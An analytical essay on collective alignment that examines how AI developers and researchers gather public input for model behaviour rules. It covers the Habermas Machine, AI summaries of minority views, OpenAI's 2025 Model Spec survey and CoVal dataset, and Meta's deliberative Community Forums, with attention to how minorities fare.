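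Participants, usually in groups of five, write their opinions privately. One language model then drafts several group statements. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions in a simulated ranked-choice election in which everyone's vote counts equally. Participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the group votes again. One question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other.

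The team compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. In each group, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, wrote the group's statement and could earn a bonus if the others preferred it. The others preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The mediators were not professionals, so this is a modest win. Separate raters judged the AI's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings showed no statistically significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

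The claim that the system protects minorities rests mainly on a different measurement. The team used software to turn each opinion and group statement into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning, then used these numbers to place each text on a line between "disagree" and "agree". From these positions, they calculated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

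People's own opinions tended to move towards the majority. Among rounds that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 percent and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. In one set of groups, the share in full agreement rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Tessler and colleagues found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far it moved towards the majority, which suggests mere exposure was not the cause. Writing in private also removes some of the pressure to conform, so persuasion is plausible, though some participants may have just given way.

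The figure of 0.36 is less reassuring for a small social minority. It measures which side a text is on, not whether the text keeps the minority's reasons or the exception they asked for. "Minority" here also means the people on the less popular side of one question in a group of about five, often two people. If a social minority makes up 5 percent of the population, about 77 percent of randomly formed groups of five will include none of its members, and about 90 percent of the remaining groups will include only one.

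In a follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge several ways the system could disadvantage a minority. The model that predicts rankings may misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. The original system also did nothing to ensure that the drafts covered a range of views, and a view left out of the drafts could not win. In much larger groups, aiming for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

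They suggest handling 1,000 people by splitting them into 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then within clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at each stage, which is an advantage over a single summary of 1,000 opinions. But a thinly spread minority might do badly. If 50 of the 1,000 people live far from a clinic and the seating is random, about 60 of the tables will have none of them, and most of the others will have one. If each table's statement leaves out its lone dissenter's point, later rounds can't recover it. Seating the 50 together would preserve their view for longer, but the organiser would have to know in advance which minority matters.

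*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports two objections to making consensus the goal. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be structured to reach it. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of what to optimise already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. The 2024 paper's partial answer is that a group statement can set out a range of opinions, and people can endorse it as a fair record of a settled disagreement. Such a statement works for a report to a legislature but less well for a behaviour rule, which has to tell the model what to do.

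### AI summaries of a thousand opinions

Sponsors with thousands of written comments may ask a language model to summarise them, without a simulated election or a round of critiques. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, found that such summaries represent minority opinions less well than other opinions.

They collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated an AI-written summary, including on how well it captured their view. The team trained an automatic judge on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

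For the test on minorities, the team gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. It identified minority opinions in two ways. First, it asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. These minority opinions scored up to 0.08 lower on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Second, it used software to find opinions whose content was unusual compared with others on the same side or topic, and the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. For opinions picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

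These gaps look small, but so does the difference between the best and worst of the 18 models, which was about 0.07 in overall score. The larger doubt is about the accuracy of the AI judge, whose scores correlated at about 0.48 with human ratings, far better than the other AI judges tested but still moderate. The judge may also be worse at recognising an unusual or hesitant opinion when the summary includes it, and comparing with random opinions doesn't rule this out. The direction of the result is probably right, but its size is uncertain.

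The groups identified by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10 percent. Some participants felt they were in a minority although they had written something common, such as that more data was needed on tariffs. Others wrote something rare without feeling unusual, like the person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a summary could leave that out without wronging anyone. Neither definition identifies people whom a rule would seriously affect, so closing both gaps might still leave the ten people far from a clinic unprotected.

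These findings are compatible with the Habermas Machine's 0.36 because the two studies measured different things. Tessler and colleagues measured which way a statement leaned in groups of five, where dissenters could criticise the draft and vote on a new one, while Zhu and colleagues measured whether a one-off summary of 1,000 opinions covered each opinion. In Zhu and colleagues' broader tests, summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 but not beyond that, so a sponsor can't assume that more comments will produce a fuller summary.

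### Maximising the worst-off group's score

A developer can protect a minority by changing what the training maximises. Under a max-min rule, the developer fits a separate reward model for each group of raters and favours the answer whose lowest group score is highest. In the invented example, the lowest scores are −20 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, so C wins. Kirk and colleagues cite MaxMin-RLHF, a training method named after this rule, as one approach to collective alignment.

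The protection can deprive everyone else of large gains. If a fourth answer gave each of the 90 a gain of 10 and each of the ten a loss of 0.1, max-min would still choose C, because C's lowest score is higher. Average welfare would be 0.86 instead of 8.99.

The rule also requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences. In a predecessor to the Habermas Machine, researchers tried a range of such rules, from weighing everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied participant. The 2026 paper calls the comparison questionable and warns that participants could gain by exaggerating how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings avoid that problem, but they lose the difference between +1 and −20, which was the reason for protecting the ten raters. Bradley-Terry scores don't solve this, because adding 5 to all of a group's scores leaves every prediction unchanged, so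 a developer has to choose a zero point before it can say which group is worst off.

Max-min also depends on who defines the groups, normally the developer. Suppose the developer groups raters by gender, and the ten people who live far from a clinic are five men and five women. With 50 men and 50 women, each group votes 45 to 5 for A, so even the worst-off group seems satisfied. Grouping by distance from a clinic would reveal the problem, but the developer would have to think of distance beforehand and ask the raters about it. Software that finds groups from voting patterns, which Anthropic's 2023 experiment used for its group-aware consensus score, would probably miss these ten people too.

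### Selecting statements in proportion to support

Another remedy is to select several statements instead of one. Fish and colleagues' generative social choice uses a language model to help produce a slate that represents people's free-form opinions proportionally. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, credits the method with guarantees of representation, which systems that seek a single consensus statement don't offer.

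The principle resembles proportional representation in a parliament. If a slate of ten statements has to represent 100 people, any ten who agree with each other are entitled to one statement. The people far from a clinic would get a statement that the assistant should explain what to do until a doctor is available, even if nobody else supported it.

Nobody has to define the groups in advance, since they emerge from who supports which statement. But whoever sets the length of the slate decides how small a minority can be and still count. With five statements, a group in a sample of 100 would need 20 people. In a sample of 1,000, a minority of 50 would need a slate of 20 statements. The language model also has to draft a statement that the minority would support and predict that support correctly, and the Habermas Machine may fail to do this for people who express themselves unusually.

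A slate also still has to be turned into a behaviour rule. If it includes both "always send the user to a doctor" and "explain what to do first", the model can't follow both with the same user. The developer could let the answer depend on the user's situation, but someone has to write that rule, which gives the sponsor back the discretion that voting was supposed to limit. Proportional selection is therefore better suited to deciding which views the drafters of a rule must consider than to writing the rule.

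### Publishing dissent

The easiest remedy is to publish the disagreement along with the result. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about individual disagreements before combining opinions. In the invented case, the developer would report that 90 of 100 raters preferred A and that ten objected because they can't easily reach a doctor. A reader who had never thought about distance from a clinic would then understand why it matters to the choice.

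Publishing dissent doesn't change the outcome, since a sponsor can print the objection and still train on A. Someone also still has to choose whether to break the results down by age, region or income. Releasing individual ratings with profiles, as PRISM does, lets outsiders try groupings that the sponsor overlooked or preferred to avoid. But it also puts privacy at risk, especially for people in small groups, who are easiest to identify. Written objections let dissenters describe themselves, but a sponsor with thousands of them will want an AI summary, which may leave out the unusual ones.

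Publication seems worthwhile in any case, because it is the only remedy of the three that lets outsiders check the others. For rules that could cause serious harm, the developer also needs a way to act on a well-founded objection from a few people, and no formula for combining votes can identify which objections are well founded.

### The 2026 debate on consulting the public through chatbots

Besides an independent citizens' assembly, Landemore has proposed a much faster process that would start with the AI companies themselves. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, she argues that there may not be time for years of in-person deliberation. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and she says no government or international body has ever had two-way contact with so many people at once.

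Her plan has three tiers. In the first, AI models would ask people around the world what they want from the technology and what it should never do, and would turn the answers into an interim draft within months. Next, people would deliberate online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results. She hopes for a global constitution for AI that most people would find acceptable.

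"Most people" is a weak standard for protecting minorities, since even 5 percent of the world's population is roughly 400 million people. Landemore recognizes this danger and suggests reporting the first tier's results by region. This could show, for example, where a Western emphasis on individual privacy differs from the concern with data sovereignty and development that she considers more common in Africa and India. Regional results would be better than a global average, but they can still hide minorities within each region.

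She also concedes that the AI models doing the summarising are not neutral. She cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and showed less moral diversity than exists among people worldwide. One of her suggestions is to have several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of the positions taken and abandoned, though she notes that a few companies would still control all the models.

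Landemore tells Anthropic's chief executive that the company's own researchers have already proved that the first tier can work and scale, but the evidence is weaker than that. In the 2023 experiment, about 1,000 Americans voted on short statements, and no language model combined their views. She also mentions that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. That shows a company can collect opinions quickly on a large scale, but the interviews asked users how they use AI and what they hope to use it for, which is easier than getting them to agree on rules. Nobody has shown that a model can merge the views of hundreds of millions of people without losing small groups, and Zhu and colleagues' results at 1,000 are not encouraging.

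Others share Landemore's optimism about scale but would give AI a smaller role. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, note that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, while an AI can summarise or moderate the contributions of one more participant at little extra cost. They acknowledge that AI summaries often under-represent minorities and that preserving minority perspectives is technically difficult. They want language models kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, doubts that democratic institutions can currently govern AI-assisted deliberation.

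Gardels, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, points to Engaged California as an already working example of something like the second tier. It is a state-run platform for AI-assisted public deliberation, where participants are now discussing AI's effects on work and society.

Landemore responds to worries about who is left out by noting that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected the documents instead of voiding them. This is a fair argument for starting with an imperfect draft, but women had to live under those constitutions for a very long time before the correction came. In her plan, the correction depends on the slower tiers, which she would hold "if time permits". If AI companies began training models on the interim draft in the meantime, any minority it had missed would be living with the result before the first assembly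 met.

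## OpenAI's 2025 survey on its Model Spec: who frames the questions and who decides

OpenAI began funding experiments with public input in May 2023. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), offered ten grants of $100,000 for democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), also from OpenAI, reports that nearly 1,000 applicants competed for them. The news site Rappler reported that one winning team, Collective Dialogues, found that people considered a process more legitimate when it combined AI with non-AI steps, such as a final public vote. Taking part also made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI behaviour.

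OpenAI formed a Collective Alignment team in January 2024 to build public input into its products, according to the news site OODA Loop. The study it published in August 2025 went further than the grants, because OpenAI asked people about behaviour covered by its Model Spec and then edited the Spec in response.

### What participants saw

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to read the material in English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Chileans who can read English well enough to take part, for example, are probably better educated than most Chileans. OpenAI acknowledges that the language requirement biased the sample.

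Participants did not have to read the Model Spec. They saw invented user messages, each with four possible answers. OpenAI had a model write three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the best response, and GPT-4o, one of its models at the time, wrote the fourth. Each participant reviewed five to 20 messages, ranked the answers to each one and explained the ranking.

Participants also rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own, according to *CoVal*, a later account of the same data (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). In one of the messages, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

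The Americans who voted on principles for Anthropic in 2023 saw no sample answers, whereas OpenAI's participants could see the behaviour they were judging. But they judged it one conversation at a time and, unlike participants in Meta's forums, never discussed it with each other.

### How the choice of prompts sets the agenda

OpenAI wrote the prompts to cover 12 parts of the February 2025 Spec where it thought people could reasonably want different things. Hitzig and colleagues list these parts, which include fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty, how to refuse a request, erotica, and the targeted manipulation of political views.

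The list leaves out questions about whose interests the model serves. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three stated goals. It also requires the model to follow the instructions of a business that builds a product on it over those of the product's users, unless a higher rule overrides them. Some participants might have objected to either, but neither the company's goals nor this order of priority is among the 12 topics.

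OpenAI's selection has a practical justification, since a person can compare two answers to a question about polygyny in a few minutes but cannot easily judge a corporate priority that way. The company also disclosed that it chose the prompts and that this influenced the feedback. Still, by deciding which rules were subjective enough to ask about, OpenAI also decided which ones to treat as settled.

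Critics had raised this problem during the grant programme. Democracy Technologies, a publication about digital participation, noted that the questions OpenAI suggested to the grant teams did not cover transparency, the copyright of training data or the use of resources, the issues that drew the most criticism of the company. It asked whether anyone would trust a process on oil regulation if an oil company paid for it and chose the questions. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, objected that the programme assumed AI should be part of democratic decision-making.

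The choice of four answers for each prompt narrowed the agenda further. If the best response to the manager was not among them, no participant could rank it first. Participants could describe that response in a criterion of their own, but OpenAI did not show the criterion to anyone else.

### What 80 percent agreement means

Participants hadn't read the Spec, so OpenAI measured their agreement with it indirectly. It built the Model Spec Ranker, an AI model that receives the text of the Spec and ranks the same four answers according to it. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI concluded that the public largely agreed with its rules.

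The percentage probably refers to pairs of answers. Four answers form six pairs, so at 80 percent the participant and the ranker ordered nearly five of the six the same way. Random ordering would match three on average. That baseline should be higher if some answers are obviously bad. For example, if everyone, including the ranker, puts the same answer last, three pairs match automatically, and 80 percent overall means only 60 percent on the other three.

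An average can also hide a group that disagrees strongly. Suppose the ranker agrees with 900 of the participants 84 percent of the time and with the other 100 participants 40 percent of the time. The average is still about 80 percent (0.9 × 84 + 0.1 × 40 = 79.6), but the Spec matches the choices of those 100 people less often than a coin toss would. They might share a religion, a nationality or only their politics. OpenAI left disagreement among participants for future research, but it published the data, so outsiders can look for such a group.

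The mix of prompts also affects the average. OpenAI found high agreement on honesty about uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Suppose agreement is 90 percent on the easier topics and 60 percent on the contentious ones. The average is 80 percent if two-thirds of the prompts cover easier topics but 70 percent if only one-third do, even though nobody's views have changed. OpenAI also reported agreement for individual sections of the Spec, which is more useful than the overall figure because it does not depend on this mix.

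The ranker also may not have measured agreement with the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the underlying model on data about human preferences, and it concedes that this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules. If the Spec is vague about a case, the ranker may rank by what people usually like. Participants would then agree with the ranker because both reflect common taste, even if the text of the Spec had little effect on the ranking.

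Some later results strengthen this suspicion. Hitzig and colleagues scored the original answers using the criteria that participants had rated or written, and the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on only 61 percent of pairs. It would be odd if a document that participants had never read predicted their choices much better than their own criteria did. The two figures are not directly comparable, and the scoring method was crude, so these results are far from proof. Running the ranker without the Spec to see how far agreement fell would have been a useful check.

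The ranker may also have misread the Spec on politics, one of the areas where it disagreed with OpenAI's participants. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers, mainly by having a developer's model judge its own answers against that developer's rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on average, and lower on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 is older than the ranker and was doing a different task, but part of the disagreement on politics may still come from the ranker's errors rather than from a dispute between the public and the Spec.

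### From rankings to proposed rules

OpenAI turned the largest disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording for the Spec. It then ran the ranker with the new wording and kept the proposals that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI tried this with large batches of conversations and with one conversation at a time, and the two sets of proposals overlapped substantially.

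Any method that selects rules by average agreement can disadvantage a minority. In the invented case of the 900 and the 100, rewriting a rule might raise agreement among the 900 from 84 to 86 percent and lower it among the 100 from 40 to 30 percent. Average agreement would rise from 79.6 to 80.4 percent, so the rewrite would count as an improvement. The same problem arises when developers pool preferences to train a reward model, but here it affects the wording of the rules.

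In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or did not address it. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to take indirect signs of suicidal intent seriously. But one person can't read the explanations of a much larger public, and a researcher's own views can easily influence which patterns seem important.

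OpenAI then sorted the proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec's principles already supported, and changes of principle. It said proposals were less likely to succeed if they concerned rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy. In an internal review, staff weighed the public's preferences alongside product changes already under way, safety policy and practical limits. They also considered risks the survey could not show, such as whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. The researchers revised the proposals by hand during this review.

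Participants never saw the final proposals. OpenAI acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant, and that the only way to be sure would be to ask them about the proposed change and its effects. This would have been feasible, since 685 of the original participants came back to judge new answers in a follow-up study on the same data. OpenAI could have shown a similar group the old and new wording, with an example of how each would affect a response. This check would also have been closer to the final vote in the Collective Dialogues team's findings on legitimacy.

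### What OpenAI adopted, deferred and refused

OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) agree on three outcomes. The table's last column gives the rule in the Spec that OpenAI published on October 27, 2025.

| Subject | Decision | OpenAI's reason | Rule in October 2025 |
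|---|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer wording adopted | Consistent with existing policy | Allowed for any politician, party or campaign, unless it exploits traits of a person or group to manipulate them |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale | Barred, and users and developers cannot override this |
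| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | More research and product work needed on safeguards | Barred outside artistic, scientific and similar contexts |

The adopted change was modest. According to OwnYourAI, the old text already allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic or subject. Someone could have read "general" as excluding a speech for a named candidate. The new wording clearly allows one, and OpenAI gives such a speech as an example.

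OpenAI had a stronger reason for refusing tailored political content than participants were likely to think of. In one of the Spec's examples, a 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his view. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but nothing designed to persuade him in particular. Otherwise, anyone could get around the ban by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant ranking four answers to that message would see a man who wants his opinions challenged, and might well prefer the answer that challenges them best.

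The refusal is therefore defensible, but it also exposes a flaw in the study. OpenAI asked people about behaviour governed by a rule without explaining the rule's purpose, then discounted their answers partly because they had not considered that purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, and did not necessarily capture wider effects such as political targeting at scale. If OpenAI had briefly explained the rule's purpose and then asked for a second ranking, it would have learned how many participants still wanted tailored persuasion.

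On erotica, by contrast, participants and OpenAI wanted much the same thing. OpenAI says in the October Spec that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" since the Spec's first release in May 2024, and that it was exploring how to allow erotica in age-appropriate settings. The survey added support for something the company was already considering. It did little to help decide what safeguards were still needed, because participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk that users become emotionally dependent on the model. The ban also sits at a level of the Spec that lets OpenAI vary it by product or user age, so the company could relax it without letting every developer do the same.

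### Is the charge of participation washing fair?

The first argument for the charge is that participants did not move OpenAI away from a position it held in any of these three cases. OpenAI clarified a rule in one, kept a ban in another, and in the third continued to explore something it already had in mind. The second argument is that OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts, the answers and the ranker, and its own staff made every final decision.

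Some of OpenAI's language suggests that the public has much more power than that. In the Spec, OpenAI commits to the principle that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. In a March 2026 post, it described collective alignment as a way to help maintain that control. But a survey whose results the company can set aside gives the public no control over the rules. The same post more accurately lists public feedback as one of several recurring inputs, alongside internal issues, policy changes and new products.

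OpenAI did change the Spec, though, and the new political wording was in force within two months of the study. Anthropic's 2023 experiment, by comparison, added one principle to Claude's constitution. OpenAI also reported popular proposals it had not adopted and explained why, so others can dispute those decisions. It released the data and listed the study's weaknesses, including that a largely automated process might lack legitimacy because people would find it hard to interpret.

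This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, and it is better documented than most. The charge of participation washing fits the claim about keeping humanity in control, but it seems too harsh for the whole study, since OpenAI described the study as an early-stage experiment and acted on at least some of the results.

The Odyssean Institute criticizes the 2023 grants more broadly, calling them purely advisory and likening them to market research because they had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. It cites a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense as an example of something the public had no say in. The institute has its own process to promote, but its point about the grants is sound. It applies less fully to the 2025 study, which influenced a document that OpenAI trains its commercial models to follow. Even so, participants' answers could not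 affect which models OpenAI released, when, or to whom.

A company can reasonably consult people about how its chatbot behaves without giving them a vote on its contracts. Democracy Technologies argues that such consultations are most credible when they deal with a company's internal affairs, and that a company-run process on rules for the whole industry is closer to lobbying. It suggested asking whether to outsource the labelling of toxic content to low-paid workers in Kenya. The Model Spec is internal in this sense because it governs only OpenAI's models, but asking about erotica and political speeches is much safer for the company than asking about wages.

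### What the CoVal dataset adds

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released CoVal, a dataset built from the criteria that participants had rated and written in the original study. After cleaning, it contains 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. Unlike a ranking alone, the criteria give a possible reason why someone preferred one answer, such as wanting more evidence or less moralising.

Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the criteria. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, even when they contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are compatible and do not repeat each other. The researchers warn that this core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

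One prompt, about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, shows what the core version can leave out. The full version has one criterion for including relevant Islamic context and another for avoiding religious commentary unless the user requests it. The core version's criteria are a neutral tone, sourced facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. It omits the criterion on Islamic context, which may have come from someone who knew more about the subject than most participants. Readers can at least see the omission because both versions are available.

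The survey collected little data on small groups. About 17 people reviewed each prompt on average. If a minority made up 5 percent of participants and OpenAI assigned prompts at random, about 42 percent of prompts would have had no reviewer from that minority. When a member of the minority wrote a criterion, nobody else rated it, so the data can't show whether others would have supported it after reading it. The chance to win that support is one of the main things a minority needs from a public process.

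The researchers tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts, with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings before comparing them with the scores, agreement rose to about 75 percent. The criteria predict the group's average preference much better than any one person's, and a developer can learn little from a high score about how many people would dislike the answer.

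Another prompt shows why a developer should not simply train a model to meet the participants' criteria. A parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion is that the model should remain neutral and avoid personal opinions, while another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would endorse the second, but it is not neutral, and a model that followed it would not give a family with traditional religious beliefs the help it asked for. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria are the participants' views and not OpenAI's, and they recommend the scores mainly for research and diagnosis. Someone who thinks a criterion is wrong can remove it, recalculate the scores and see whether the same model still scores highest.

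## Meta's deliberative forums: can participants be informed by a sponsor?

Meta consults the public through Community Forums. Participants study briefing materials about a technology, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then fill in a survey. The first forums, in 2022, dealt with climate misinformation and with bullying in Meta's virtual worlds. Since 2023 they have dealt with AI. Meta admits people who know little about AI and tries to inform them, unlike Anthropic's 2023 experiment, which screened them out.

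The difficulty is that Meta has an interest in what participants learn. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviewed deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned, asking what each was for, how it worked and what came of it. Meta and its partners have published a lot about how Meta's forums worked but very little about their results.

### Why uninformed answers are a problem

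Most people will answer a survey question even if they have never thought about the issue. Someone who has never wondered whether chatbots should respond to emotional cues may rely on the question's wording to choose an answer, and might answer differently a week later. If a company bases behaviour rules on such answers, the rules partly reflect how it worded the questions.

People also have little reason to study the question before answering. In a survey of 1,000 people, one answer changes the result by a tenth of a percentage point, while reading up on AI could take a weekend. Economists call it rational ignorance when people stay uninformed because learning would take more effort than it is worth.

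Some participants in Meta's October 2023 forum on chatbots started with no opinion on the questions and formed one by the end. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that the share of American participants with no opinion on whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to its role fell from 24 to 13 percent. Among Germans, the share with no opinion on whether chatbots meant for amusement should favour edgy answers fell from 19 to 5 percent.

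Even people who did not attend changed their answers. A control group in each country filled in surveys before and after the event but received no information. On a scale from 0 to 10, the American control group's average support for letting AI assistants give potentially offensive responses fell from 5.3 to 4.8.

### How Deliberative Polling works

The forums use Deliberative Polling, a method from Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which the political scientist James Fishkin directs. The method is meant to measure what people would think if they had good information and time to discuss it.

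A polling firm surveys a large sample and asks who would be willing to take part. Some of the volunteers get an invitation, and others form the control group. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal, then meet by video in groups of eight to ten. Software moderates the discussion by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who haven't spoken, stepping in when someone is rude and moving the group through the agenda. Towards the end of each discussion, it helps the group agree on questions for a panel of experts, who answer them in a session for all the groups. Small-group and expert sessions alternate, and at the end everyone answers the survey again.

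Unlike the Habermas Machine, Deliberative Polling does not aim for a statement that everyone can endorse. It produces two sets of ratings. To find the effect of taking part, the researchers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, American participants' support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.96, from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's support also fell, by 0.37, from 5.14 to 4.77. Taking part therefore lowered support by about 0.6, and more than a third of the participants' drop would probably have happened anyway.

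The 2023 forum took place over a weekend. It had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another 1,108 people were in the control groups. Participants in each country deliberated separately in their own language. The agenda had 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem and what they should remember about a user.

Fishkin said the forum had revealed "the public's considered judgments", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. Whether it did depends on how much participants learned, how closely they resembled the public and who chose the information they were given.

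### What participants learned

Participants took a five-question quiz before and after the event. The briefing materials contained all the answers. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly before and after.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of using chatbots | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Challenges of using chatbots | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
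| How chatbots work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What a hallucination is | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data language models train on | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

The share of correct answers, averaged over the five questions, rose by about 11 percentage points in Germany, 9 in Spain and the United States, and 4 in Brazil. The largest gains were on the meaning of "hallucination", the term for a chatbot making something up. After the forums, participants still got only about half the answers right in the United States and a third in Brazil.

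Some of the improvement may not be learning. Chang and colleagues do not compare the quiz results with the control group's, so we can't tell how much people improved just by seeing the questions twice. They also found that gains on questions with one right answer were accompanied by fewer "don't know" answers, which they interpreted as people gaining new knowledge rather than correcting mistakes. But people may also have guessed more. If 20 percent of participants switched from "don't know" to a random guess among four options, the share of correct answers would rise by five points without any learning. Guessing is unlikely to explain gains of 15 or 20 points, but it could explain many of the smaller ones.

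The quiz also tested general facts about chatbots rather than what participants needed to know to make their decisions. Someone deciding whether a chatbot should be allowed to draw out a user's deepest feelings would benefit more from evidence about how lonely people react to this than from knowing what data the model was trained on. Participants may have learned relevant information from the experts or from each other, but the quiz could not show whether they did.

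### Which opinions changed

Stanford compared changes in participants' views on 36 proposals in each country with changes in the control group, which made 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, and about seven would be expected by chance. Spain had 11, Germany eight, Brazil seven and the United States four. The American result is not far above the two or so expected by chance.

The clearest effects concerned personal data. Taking part lowered support for using past conversations without telling the user by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain. It raised support for using them if users are told and can view and delete their chat history, by 1.0 points in Spain, 0.6 in Brazil and 0.5 in the United States. German participants moved in the same directions, though not by statistically significant amounts, and this consistency across four separate samples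 is better evidence than a large shift in one country would be.

In Germany, the largest apparent effect of taking part was a 1.0-point rise in support for drawing information mainly from the user's national organisations. But participants' support rose by only 0.48 points. The rest came from a 0.53-point fall in the control group, which had read and discussed nothing.

Meta's summary of the results is less careful. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer, the company's governance director, writes that most participants would let chatbots use past conversations if people are informed, and that deliberation increased this agreement. In Stanford's tables, agreement rose in Spain and the United States but fell slightly in Brazil and Germany. After subtracting the control group's change, the effect was significant only in Spain. Agreement rose in all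 four countries for the stricter version of the proposal, which also lets users view and delete their history. Broxmeyer does not mention that participants turned against undisclosed use, even though the shift in Brazil on that proposal was the largest effect in the study.

She also writes that participants' perspectives changed by as much as 20.5 percent on some questions. The only matching figure in Stanford's tables is the increase in Germans who could define a hallucination, which measures knowledge rather than perspective. The largest change in the share of participants supporting or opposing a proposal was about 16 points. Both mistakes make the forum's results look more favorable to Meta than they were, though anyone can check them against Stanford's published tables.

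### Who gave up a weekend

The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants from online panels that people choose to join. It surveyed 16,344 people, of whom 5,476 were interested in the forum. Of these, 3,974 were invited and 1,545 took part, or 9.4 percent of everyone surveyed. That percentage slightly understates people's willingness to take part, because the other 1,502 interested people were assigned to control groups and could not attend. If everyone interested had been invited and turnout had been the same, about 13 percent would have taken part.

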